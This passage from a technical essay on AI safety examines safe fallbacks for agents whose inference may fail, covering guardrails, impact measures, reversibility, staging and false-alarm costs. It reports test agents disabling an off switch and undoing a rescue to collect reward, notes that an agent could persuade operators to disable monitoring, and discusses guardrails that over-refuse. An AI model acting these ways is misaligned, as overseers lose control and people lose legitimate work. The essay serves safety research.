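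They call this growth "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. The share of steps on which the agent makes a request shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). Cutting that share tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps if one number describes the situation (*n* = 1), and 10²² times as many if ten numbers do (*n* = 10). The agent needs earlier requests near every situation it may meet, and in ten dimensions halving the distance *r* multiplies the number needed by about 1,000.

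Some earlier work avoided this growth by assuming a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 2019 algorithm by Vanessa Kosoy that can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one. But the algorithm uses a posterior over a finite set of hypotheses, and its bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, asked what an agent can do without a mentor if it may either abstain or follow a baseline policy. An algorithm that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting helps, and its average regret can't be made to vanish. Otherwise, an agent that starts cautiously can succeed when situations arrive independently from one distribution, although the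 bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The model assumes that abstaining is safe, which is false when, for example, a patient needs insulin.

### Whether the mentor is good enough

These results mostly compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is poor. If a nurse's choices cause serious harm once in 10,000 doses, the chance of at least one such harm within 10,000 doses is 63%, and a program with zero regret relative to the nurse has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

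A mentor with a good average record may still often be wrong when asked, because the system hands over the cases it finds difficult. Suppose the nurse chooses badly for 1% of ordinary patients and 10% of unusual ones. If nine in ten requests concern unusual patients, she is wrong on 9.1% of requests. One error can also lead to others, since the distance rule reuses her answer for every similar situation. Developers should therefore measure a mentor's error rate on the cases that trigger requests.

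It also matters whether the system asks the mentor to choose an action or to approve one it proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. A nurse who picks a dose herself can stay within what she knows, but if she has to approve a treatment plan that the program invented, she must find any flaw in it. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly distinguish their agent, whose mentors need to know only one safe action, from a 2018 method in which a human blocks catastrophic actions.

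The theorems also don't account for how automation affects the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume the mentor's policy is fixed. Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor's behaviour to change over time, but their bounds on bad events require that it not depend on whether the imitator or the mentor chose the earlier actions. A nurse who loses practice because the program now chooses most doses violates that condition, and she gets less practice as requests become rarer.

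### Whether a person can take over in time

In all of these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the example of a human driver who takes over in emergencies, but they argue mathematically and do not test whether drivers can do this.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 shows how such a hand-over can fail. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots took over, but the aircraft stalled and they did not recover it. It hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. One accident does not show how often people fail to take over, but here the fault that disconnected the autopilot also deprived the pilots of reliable information. A nurse would face the same problem if the program rejected a posterior because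 of a faulty glucose sensor and then showed her its readings.

Delay alone can rule out a human fallback. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier example has to switch to its backup controller 50 metres from an obstacle. If it relied on a driver who took five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, it would have to alert the driver 140 metres from the obstacle. The F-16 pilot who passed out could not have responded to any request. A person is more useful once the system is in a safe state, as with the rover that stopped by itself and then waited for someone to confirm that it could continue.

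People often find it easier to answer several requests in a row than the same number scattered over time. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Hoque and others that starts asking when the predicted error passes a threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. This leads to more requests in total but fewer interruptions.

### When the posterior is the problem

The pessimistic agents use the posterior to decide whether to ask the mentor, so a bad posterior can stop them from asking. If an approximate posterior drops every hypothesis under which a plan leads to −*L*, the golden-handcuffs agent computes a value near 1 and proceeds. Diagnostics could trigger the request instead, but the bounds on the number of requests would then no longer apply. Those bounds hold because each answer, or the data that come with it, removes some of the agent's uncertainty about the world or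 the mentor. The nurse's choice of dose would not fix the problem a diagnostic detects, such as a stuck chain or a badly trained network.

More data can even increase the number of requests. The network for the LISA detector lost sample efficiency as the data became more informative. If an insulin network did the same, the program would ask the nurse more often as a patient's record grew. The distance rule of Plaut and colleagues does not depend on a posterior, but it requires perfect distances between situations, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. No such detector exists, and if the system mistakes an unfamiliar patient for a familiar one, it will not ask the nurse.

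## Whether an agent with open-ended actions has a safe fallback

When a system rejects a posterior and no mentor can answer in time, it still has to do something, even if that only means waiting. A car can brake, because engineers know in advance what braking does. It is much less clear what the safe fallback would be for an agent that can send emails, move money, edit databases and run its own code. The usual answer is that the agent can stop.

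### Withholding as the safe option

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on this answer. The paper describes a predictor, *Q*, that answers questions about the world, and a guardrail that decides whether to release each answer. Designers first name a harmful event *H*. The guardrail then queries the predictor for the probability of *H* if the system releases the answer, and again for its probability if the system withholds it. With *c* for the context, the change in the log-odds of harm is

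$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

with any decrease counted as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system outputs "noprediction" instead of the answer, which can trigger a fallback.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.2% if the system withholds an answer and 0.6% if it releases it. Then Δ is 1.10. With α at 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the system withholds the answer. Because the rule compares odds, it becomes lenient when the background risk is high. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 20% to 30%, Δ is only 0.54, so the system releases it despite the ten-percentage-point increase in risk.

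According to the paper, the rule suits settings where withholding is the conservative option and leads to inaction, because Δ measures only how much risk releasing adds compared with withholding. Where withholding carries its own risk, the threshold needs a separate analysis. An agent also needs a conservative default action or policy for cases where its proposed action looks riskier. The paper does not construct such a default and leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work.

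The same predictor also estimates both sides of the comparison, so an error cancels out only if it multiplies both odds by the same factor. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 1% if it releases it, so that Δ is 2.31. If the predictor wrongly puts the risk of withholding at 1% too, Δ is zero and the system releases the answer. A predictor that estimates the risk of acting perfectly can therefore still let a dangerous action through if it overestimates the risk of stopping. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *GURU*, a paper on their company's system for engineering and space operations, that a learned model's confidence cannot replace an independent check because it shares every blind spot of the model it judges.

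Releases that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable total risk. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, well below the threshold, and these increases add. After 100 releases, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher, so a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore sets a second limit on the whole deployment. It states that designers must check or assume that the system meets this limit, because the rule for single releases does not guarantee it. For a limited number of releases, designers could divide a total allowed increase in log-odds among them. A total of 1 would allow 0.01 for each of 100 releases.

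But increases in risk are not always additive. Half of a password is nearly useless, so a message containing just one half has a Δ near zero on its own. The guardrail can catch the second message only if its context includes the first, and the paper makes including this history optional.

### When stopping does harm

Refusal is still the standard response of guardrails for language-model agents, but it is not always safe, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their example is an agent that refuses to steer a car heading toward an obstacle at speed.

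Stopping can also be safe at first and dangerous later. If the insulin program controls a pump, suspending delivery protects a patient whose blood sugar is falling. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Suspending delivery for an hour may therefore be the right fallback, even though doing so for twelve hours could put the patient in hospital.

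In other tasks, stopping is safe at the beginning and the end but not in the middle. Suppose an agent moves 100,000 patient records to a new database and deletes each old copy as it goes. After 40,000 records, a diagnostic fails and the agent stops. A nurse who searches the old database now finds nothing for two in five patients and might conclude that a patient has no recorded allergies. The hospital would have been better off if the agent had never started or had finished the move.

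A fallback that moves to a supposedly safer position can do harm too. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the following month, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it commanded the car to move out of traffic instead of staying put.

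Staying still would have been right in this case, but a car that stays still after every collision will sometimes block a fast lane. The software had to choose between two fallbacks, and it based that choice on its own incorrect inference about the crash.

### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers on impact measures have argued about a closely related problem, how to choose the baseline state against which an agent's side effects are measured. An impact measure penalizes an agent for side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. The agent receives its normal reward minus β*d*(*s*, *s*′), where *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from the baseline state *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

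Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in small grid worlds. The simplest is the agent's starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt. It could have reached the goal just as quickly without interfering.

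Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces this inaction baseline to a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. The baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

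The third option compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method simulates both futures with the agent inactive from then on. This stepwise baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the tests. But the researchers had a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which a system with a doubtful posterior lacks.

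The log-odds guardrail uses the same two kinds of inaction. For a single answer, it compares releasing that answer with withholding it, leaving all others unchanged, which corresponds to the stepwise baseline. The limit on the whole deployment compares the deployment with a system that never answers, which is the inaction baseline. The single-answer comparison therefore treats damage already done as normal, a known weakness of the stepwise baseline. If earlier releases have raised the probability of harm to 20%, the guardrail can allow the next one to raise it to 30%.

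Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road to illustrate a further problem. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent measured against inaction gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A guardrail that uses inaction as its baseline could make much worse mistakes. Suppose letting go of the wheel leads to a crash with probability 90%, and a reckless swerve with probability 94%. Then Δ is 0.55 and the guardrail allows the swerve. If the baseline were following the road, with a crash risk of 1%, Δ would be 7.3. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. For an agent with many kinds of task, designers would need to know the safe default before they could measure risk against it.

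It also matters whether the agent lets anyone stop it. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when penalties counted only lost options, but not when they counted every change, including gains. Penalizing every change can, however, discourage changes that people want.

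### Four conditions for a fallback that is safe by construction

A fallback is safe by construction if its safety comes from how developers built and restricted the system, so that it holds however bad the posterior is. Such a fallback must be available from every state the system can reach, safe under every plausible model of the world, and safe for as long as it must last. Developers must also be able to verify these properties without using the doubtful posterior.

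Let *S* be the set of states in which the system might have to fall back, *M* the set of plausible models, *T* the time until something else takes over, and δ the risk that designers will tolerate. Developers need one fallback policy *f* such that

$$P_m(\text{harm before } T \mid s, f) \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and every } m \in M.$$

The policy *f* can respond differently in different states, for example by braking in one and steering in another. But it can respond only to what the system observes, because the true model is unknown.

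*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives a similar worst-case rule for proposed actions. The system allows an action only if every constraint holds for every state consistent with its uncertain measurements. In one example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, reacts after a quarter of a second and brakes at 1.6 m/s². It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.45 metres while braking, and a safety margin of 0.2 metres brings the required distance to 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that are certain to be clear, the rule blocks the motion.

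The fallback has to pass the same test. With 0.8 metres clear, the robot stops with 5 centimetres to spare. But the floor might be wet, and if the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 1.02 metres and may hit something. Blocking the next command would be correct but too late, so the robot needs a recoverable set that allows for the worst plausible floor.

Braking tests can verify the fallback independently here because they do not depend on the robot's world model. Grosvenor and colleagues base their whole system on this kind of evidence. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, and a validated physical simulator or similar reference determines the final decision. The design suits spacecraft orbits and airflow, for which such references exist, but there is no validated simulator of how a company will react to an email.

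### Doing nothing and isolation

Doing nothing meets all four conditions when nobody depends on the agent and it has left no task half finished. For example, a program that suggests explanations for an old experiment can stop producing output at any time. Its developers can show this without a model of the world, because they can see that no person or machine is waiting for the answer.

Inaction can stop being a safe fallback for a program even if its code doesn't change. Suppose the insulin program starts out by suggesting doses to a nurse who calculates her own anyway, so she can carry on if it fails. After two years, the clinic may employ fewer nurses and ask them to calculate doses only when the program tells them to. If the program then produces no output, a patient misses a dose. Developers who rely on inaction as a fallback would have to keep checking how people use the system, and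 keep someone ready to do the work.

Isolating an agent from the world is meant to keep inaction available as a harmless fallback. An agent on a computer with no network connection can write and delete files there, and the operator can shut the computer down if a diagnostic fails. Verifying the isolation requires examining the barrier but not the agent's beliefs. If the barrier holds and nobody uses the agent's output, the state of the computer does not affect safety.

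Barriers can fail, however, for example when someone misconfigures a network or overlooks a connection.

Isolation also ends as soon as someone acts on the output. A program that never touches the network can still write a treatment plan that a doctor follows, or code that a company installs. Isolation limits how the agent can affect the world but does not make its outputs safe, so each output needs its own check before release. Withholding a rejected output is safe only if nobody urgently needs it.

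### Reversible actions

A less restrictive approach allows the agent to act on the world, but only in ways that it can reverse. The fallback is then to return to an earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues make reversibility precise with a reachability function. Let *N* be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state *x* to state *y*, and let γ be a discount factor of at most 1. Then

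$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big].$$

When γ = 1, the reachability of *y* from *x* is the highest probability that any policy has of ever getting from *x* to *y*. A strict rule would allow only actions that keep the reachability of the starting state at 1.

Such a rule forbids much useful work. An agent that must keep its starting state reachable can't make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Developers could penalize irreversible actions instead of forbidding them, but a penalty that depends only on whether the starting state is still reachable hits its maximum at the first irreversible step, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

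The alternative that Krakovna and colleagues propose, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent puts out of reach:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big),$$

where 𝒮 is the set of all states and *s*′ is the baseline. They tested it in a grid world where a box blocked the agent's way. Pushing the box down took the shortest route but left it stuck in a corner. Pushing it to the right took slightly longer but let the agent move it again later. Both moves made the starting state unreachable, so the simpler measure treated them alike and the agent chose the corner. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to the right. A related measure, attainable utility, compares how much reward the agent could earn under various goals, and gave the same result. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both as versions of one general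 formula, which adds up differences in value between the actual and baseline states.

These measures have several gaps when applied to a fallback. With γ = 1, a state counts as reachable even if reaching it takes a year. A smaller γ accounts for time, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it still ignores other downsides of returning. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which they consider intractable beyond grid worlds.

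A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. An agent that switches off a hospital refrigerator to save electricity can switch it back on with one command, but the vaccines inside may have spoiled by then. If the world model includes the refrigerator but not the vaccines, the action will score as fully reversible on every measure of reachability. These measures depend on the same world model that may be wrong, so they are not an independent check.

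Reversibility can provide a safe fallback when evidence from outside the model shows that the agent can undo its actions and that they do no harm in the meantime. Suppose an agent adjusts the heating in an office between 18 and 22 degrees, and a separate thermostat enforces those limits. Any temperature in that range is harmless for a day, so the agent can return to 20 degrees or leave the setting alone. These fallbacks are safe mainly because the thermostat keeps the agent away from every temperature at which a delay would cause harm.

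### Staging and undo

Software often allows a stronger arrangement, in which the agent prepares its changes without putting them into effect. Suppose the agent that moves patient records copies them into a new database and leaves the old one in use. When all 100,000 copies are ready, the hospital switches every program to the new database in one step. If a diagnostic fails at record 40,000, the agent stops, someone discards the copies, and the nurse never sees a half-finished transfer.

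Before the switch, the fallback meets all four conditions if the old database is safe to keep using and the copying does not disturb it. Developers can verify this by checking that the agent has no permission to change the old records. They don't need a correct posterior, or even a correct model of what the records mean.

Staging delays the risky decision until the switch, which gives the system more time to run slow inference, compare samples of the records and ask a person. But the prepared changes can become outdated in the meantime. If hospital staff update 50 records a minute and the copying takes two hours, the new database will be missing 6,000 updates unless the agent adds them before the switch.

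When a change involves several databases, stopping is unsafe for a brief period. In a common protocol, a coordinating program first requests a guarantee from each database that it can make the change, then instructs them all to make it. A database that has given this guarantee must wait for the final instruction, so if the coordinator stops at that point, the affected records may stay locked until it recovers. Developers should therefore have every check finish before the coordinator requests guarantees, and keep the coordinator running even if the agent stops.

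Many actions cannot take place in a copy of the environment. Sending an email, for example, informs someone. An agent can first draft the email, prepare a payment or calculate an insulin dose, but harm can begin only when it sends the email, makes the payment or gives the dose, and the preparation does not make that final step safe.

Once an agent has committed a change, it can only try to undo it. Undoing is a weaker safeguard than staging because it starts only after the change has taken effect. If the agent restores a backup three hours after a faulty switch, the hospital loses the 9,000 legitimate updates made since the switch, unless it recorded them separately. Undoing a long series of steps is also less reliable than undoing one. If each of 100 steps is reversible with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance of reversing them all is about 90%.

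Undoing an action can be harmful even when it fully restores the earlier state. The agent that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt was undoing its own effect on the world. An insulin program that has prevented low blood sugar by reducing a dose should not restore the original dose just because its latest posterior looks unreliable. The safety of returning to the earlier state has to be established separately, before the agent acts.

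### Holding and asking

If the agent cannot safely go back, it may be able to hold its position while a person decides. A drone can hover, a pump can keep delivering a low background dose, and a shopping agent can leave the cart unpaid. The person then doesn't have to decide immediately, but the decision usually can't wait long.

Suppose a drone can hover for 12 minutes before it must start to land, and the operator's response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes. The chance that the operator takes longer than 12 minutes is e⁻²·⁴, or about 9%. The drone therefore needs a second fallback for when time runs out, one it can carry out from wherever it is hovering. If it is over a crowd, waiting only delays an unsafe landing. Holding is safe by construction only if the drone has a safe action to take when the time limit is reached, or if a reply is certain to arrive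 before then.

Asking a person for help is also an action, and it is open-ended if the agent can write the request in free-form language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes persuading operators to disable monitoring among its examples of harmful events. An agent with a faulty or manipulated world model could do this in its request for help. A fixed message, such as the name of the failed diagnostic and the raw sensor readings, gives the agent much less influence over the person, but it also gives the person less information about an unfamiliar problem.

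An experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows how much depends on the person's response. In a driving simulation, a language model played a driver, and a guardrail gave it advice in plain sentences when danger approached. The guardrail received the correct steering action from another program, so it only had to persuade the driver. With this advice, the share of runs that failed fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice it found urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Real drivers may behave differently, but a system whose fallback is to persuade a person has to allow for people who ignore it.

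### Learned recovery

Pandya and colleagues mainly propose to replace refusal with a learned recovery policy. They start from a function ℓ(*s*) that measures the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the amount left in a budget. It is negative once a failure has happened. The value of a situation *z* is the smallest margin that the best possible policy would ever reach from there:

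$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t).$$

If *V* is negative, no policy can prevent a failure. The guardrail estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over and picks the action with the highest estimated value.

The researchers trained ReGuard, a small language model with about 1 billion parameters, to do both jobs through trial and error in a simulator. In the driving test, it read a text description of the car's position and the obstacles, then steered left, right or straight ahead. The table gives the results when each policy controlled the car throughout.

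| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on actual outcomes clearly helped, although the general-purpose models had no training for this task and newer ones may do better. But the fallback still failed in nearly one run in five, so it is far from safe by construction. The monitor also overestimated the recovery policy. It classified only 56% of the actions after which recovery would fail as unsafe, so it would have allowed the other 44%.

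The experiments also show that a good recovery policy is of little use if it takes over too late. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor that recognized only actions leading to an immediate failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it was in control throughout. The combination was not substantially better than the unprotected agent, because the car was often beyond recovery by the time the monitor reacted. The same monitor had the lowest failure rate of any design when it ended the simulation instead, but a real car can't end its journey that way.

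In a shopping test, an agent had a $50 budget and a cart of seven items costing $469.89. Doing nothing would have overspent the budget by nearly $420, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. An unprotected language model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal looked safe because it lowered the total. But the four remaining items cost $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, and the agent could remove only two more. Even without the two most expensive, the total would be $50.99, so the third removal had made success impossible two steps before checkout. The model ended at $118.98, while ReGuard ended at $40.94 from the same starting cart. Across eight different carts, ReGuard stayed within budget in seven. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and the untrained smaller models succeeded in four or five.

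ReGuard can recover from situations where simple rules fail, but it does not meet the conditions for safety by construction. It learned from one simulator per task, so its results are little evidence of how it would perform under other plausible models of the world. The same network judges whether recovery is possible and carries it out, so one gap in what it learned can make both fail. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs simulators that give reliable safety outcomes, and that finding them is still an open challenge for many agent tasks.

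A learned recovery policy would be more trustworthy as the backup planner in Mehmood and colleagues' design, where a separate monitor checks every plan. But the monitor needs an accurate model of the system, and nobody has one for an agent that negotiates contracts.

### Where a safe fallback exists

No fallback is safe in every situation, because plausible models can disagree about what is safe. Suppose the insulin program loses its glucose readings late at night. Under one model, the patient's blood sugar is high and rising, and a night without insulin leads to ketoacidosis. Under another, blood sugar is already low, and any insulin makes it dangerously low. If the program gives insulin with probability *p*, it causes harm with probability 1 − *p* under the first model and *p* under the second. Whatever *p* is, the probability of harm is at least one half under at least one of the models.

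Each model has a safe action, but no action is safe under both. Better inference does not help if the missing readings were the only evidence that could distinguish the models. Developers have to prevent the situation, for example by giving the pump a second sensor, or find an action that is safe under both models, such as an alarm that reliably wakes the patient for a finger-prick test. It therefore helps to restrict the agent's actions before the check fails and to give the fallback as many options as possible.

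Developers can meet all four conditions for some restricted sets of actions. An agent that only produces answers can safely stop answering if nobody depends on them. An agent that edits a copy and has no access to the original can discard the copy at any time before its changes are committed. An agent that makes small adjustments within independently enforced limits can safely leave them in place or reverse them, provided that every setting within the limits is harmless for long enough. A machine with well-understood physics can switch to a backup controller if it does so early enough. In each case, the evidence for safety comes from permissions, physical limits or engineering tests, which stay valid when the posterior is wrong.

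These arguments don't cover an agent with open-ended actions, because it can create situations that nobody analysed. It can take over work that people then depend on, or start a process that is dangerous to interrupt. Developers also can't list every plausible model of how people, companies and other programs will react. They could let such an agent plan and draft freely in isolation, and allow it to affect the outside world only through a short list of approved actions, each with its own tested fallback. This gives up much of the flexibility that makes the agent useful, and testing each action separately is still not enough.

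For example, deleting old backups is recoverable as long as the live data are intact. Encrypting the live data with a new key is recoverable as long as the backups exist, even if someone loses the key. An agent that does both can destroy the data permanently, because if the key is lost, no usable copy remains. A list of 50 approved actions contains 1,225 pairs to check, not counting longer sequences.

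## How often rejection fires and what it costs

Even a safe fallback has a drawback each time the system uses it, such as making someone wait, leaving a task half done, or giving a nurse work that the program was supposed to take over. The total burden depends on how often the check rejects, and most rejections can be needless even when the check is good.

### Why most rejections can be false alarms

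Suppose 1% of the insulin program's posteriors are wrong in a way that matters, and the check rejects 90% of those but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 queries, 100 have wrong posteriors, and the check rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The total is 585 rejections, or 5.9% of all queries, and only 15% of the rejections are justified. The other 10 wrong posteriors are among the 9,415 accepted, so the selective risk is about 0.1%.

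In general, let ρ be the share of posteriors that are wrong, *s* the share of these that the check catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of good posteriors that it rejects. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{s\rho}{s\rho + f(1-\rho)}.$$

The table keeps *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%.

| Posteriors that are wrong | Queries rejected | Rejections that are justified | Accepted queries with a wrong posterior |
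|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 1.2% |

More accurate inference makes the system safer, but it also increases the share of rejections that are needless. With a 5% false-alarm rate and one wrong posterior in 1,000, there are about 55 needless rejections for every justified one. If 1% of posteriors are wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of all rejections to be justified.

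A check that raises 495 false alarms for every 90 wrong posteriors it catches is still worth having if acting on a wrong posterior does, on average, more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless fallback. Hobbs and colleagues compare lifts with fighter aircraft. Lift designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone, because a door that reopens for nobody does little harm when people can almost always take the stairs. An unnecessary pull-up in an F-16 interrupts a mission, so its designers accept very few false alarms.

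A check can also catch 90% of wrong posteriors on average and still never catch one kind of failure. This happens if one wrong posterior in ten is missing a mode but passes every diagnostic, and the check catches all the others. The check then gives no protection to patients whose posteriors are missing a mode.

### Interruptions in long tasks

An agent may need many queries to finish one task. If each step has a false-alarm rate of *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

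$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, false alarms interrupt 64% of 20-step tasks and 99.4% of 100-step tasks. To keep 90% of tasks free of false alarms, the rate must be about 0.5% per step for 20-step tasks and about 0.1% for 100-step tasks.

Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by loosening the threshold, but the check will then miss more failures. Suppose the diagnostic's scores for good and wrong posteriors follow bell curves of the same width, with wrong posteriors scoring higher on average. If a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 90% of wrong posteriors, one with 0.5% false alarms catches 64%. If 1% of posteriors are wrong, the number of wrong posteriors accepted per 10,000 queries rises from 10 to 36. Over a 20-step task, the chance of acting on at least one wrong posterior rises from 2% to 7%, compared with 18% without any check.

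If the agent can wait, retries can reduce interruptions without loosening the threshold. In the four test problems of the amortized workflow, retries left about 5% of flagged data sets unresolved. If retries cleared 95% of the false alarms at each step, false alarms would interrupt about 5% of 20-step tasks instead of 64%.

False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. If an unusual patient record triggers the same diagnostic at every step, the check interrupts only 5% of tasks, but it rejects every step of those tasks. The total number of rejections is the same as with independent false alarms, but they all affect patients with unusual records, for whom the program hardly works.

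How much an interruption hurts performance depends on the fallback. Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where the car could safely have driven on. One of their two safety designs completed one of 10 runs, and the other completed seven. The driving network alone completed all 10, in about 10.5 seconds each, while the completed runs with either safety design took about 15 seconds. A run ended if the car braked to a full stop, so the completion counts overstate the loss for a car that could drive on afterwards.

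### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured what an agent loses by being cautious in a small simulated game. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and at each step the agent chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten on/off features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features bring reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features that are on and have a one in the hidden vector, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit *E*, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore has to seek high rewards without exceeding *E*.

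The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible hidden vectors and updates after each reward. It tends to choose actions with a high expected reward, but a guardrail first removes every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold *C*. If the guardrail removes all ten actions, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail:

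- One averages the explosion probability over the posterior.
- Another takes the highest probability among vectors with enough posterior weight. It uses the same kind of cut-off, α, as the imitating agent of Cohen and colleagues, so a smaller α means more caution.
- A third finds the vector with the largest product of posterior weight and explosion probability, and uses that vector's explosion probability.
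- The last one knows the hidden vector and serves as a benchmark.

With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The third was about as conservative. With α close to 1, the second guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

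The first step of an episode shows why the most cautious setting refuses so much. Bengio and colleagues set *E* to the expected average reward of the best of the ten actions, which is about 4.1. For an action with five active features, all five bring reward under the most dangerous vector, so the average reward is 5 and the chance of an explosion is 81%. Averaged over all vectors, the chance is 14%. For an action with three active features, the chance is 13% under the most dangerous vector and 2% averaged over all vectors.

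With *C* at 10%, a guardrail that considers every vector therefore allows only actions with two or fewer active features, which make up 5.5% of random actions. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten actions would qualify, and the episode would end before the agent acted. The averaging guardrail allows actions with up to four active features, and would leave the agent with no action at the first step in less than 1% of episodes.

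Refusals also prevent the agent from learning that other actions are safe. An action with two active features gives evidence about only two entries of the hidden vector. The agent can't collect evidence about most of the others, because the guardrail blocks the actions that would provide it.

A larger α would reduce the refusals but lose the guarantee. Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true risk, provided that α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true vector. That weight is 1/1,024 here, so α must be below δ/1,024. All vectors start with equal weight, so any such α initially keeps every vector in consideration. The guarantee therefore requires the setting that ends 57% of episodes immediately when *C* is 10%. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

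Even the guardrail that knew the hidden vector had many explosions when *C* was 10%. A per-action limit that seems strict can be far too loose for a long task. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%.

The guardrails in this experiment reject actions because the estimated risk is high, not because the posterior is unreliable. A computer can calculate the posterior directly over the 1,024 vectors, so the experiment does not test posterior diagnostics. It also has no real fallback, since the episode ends and the agent loses its future rewards. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

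### Rates from systems in use

Some deployed systems switch to a fallback when something looks wrong. None of the triggers described here is a posterior diagnostic, so their firing rates can't be used to estimate how often an agent with such a diagnostic would fall back. These systems are more useful for showing how people respond to false alarms and how hard false alarms are to count.

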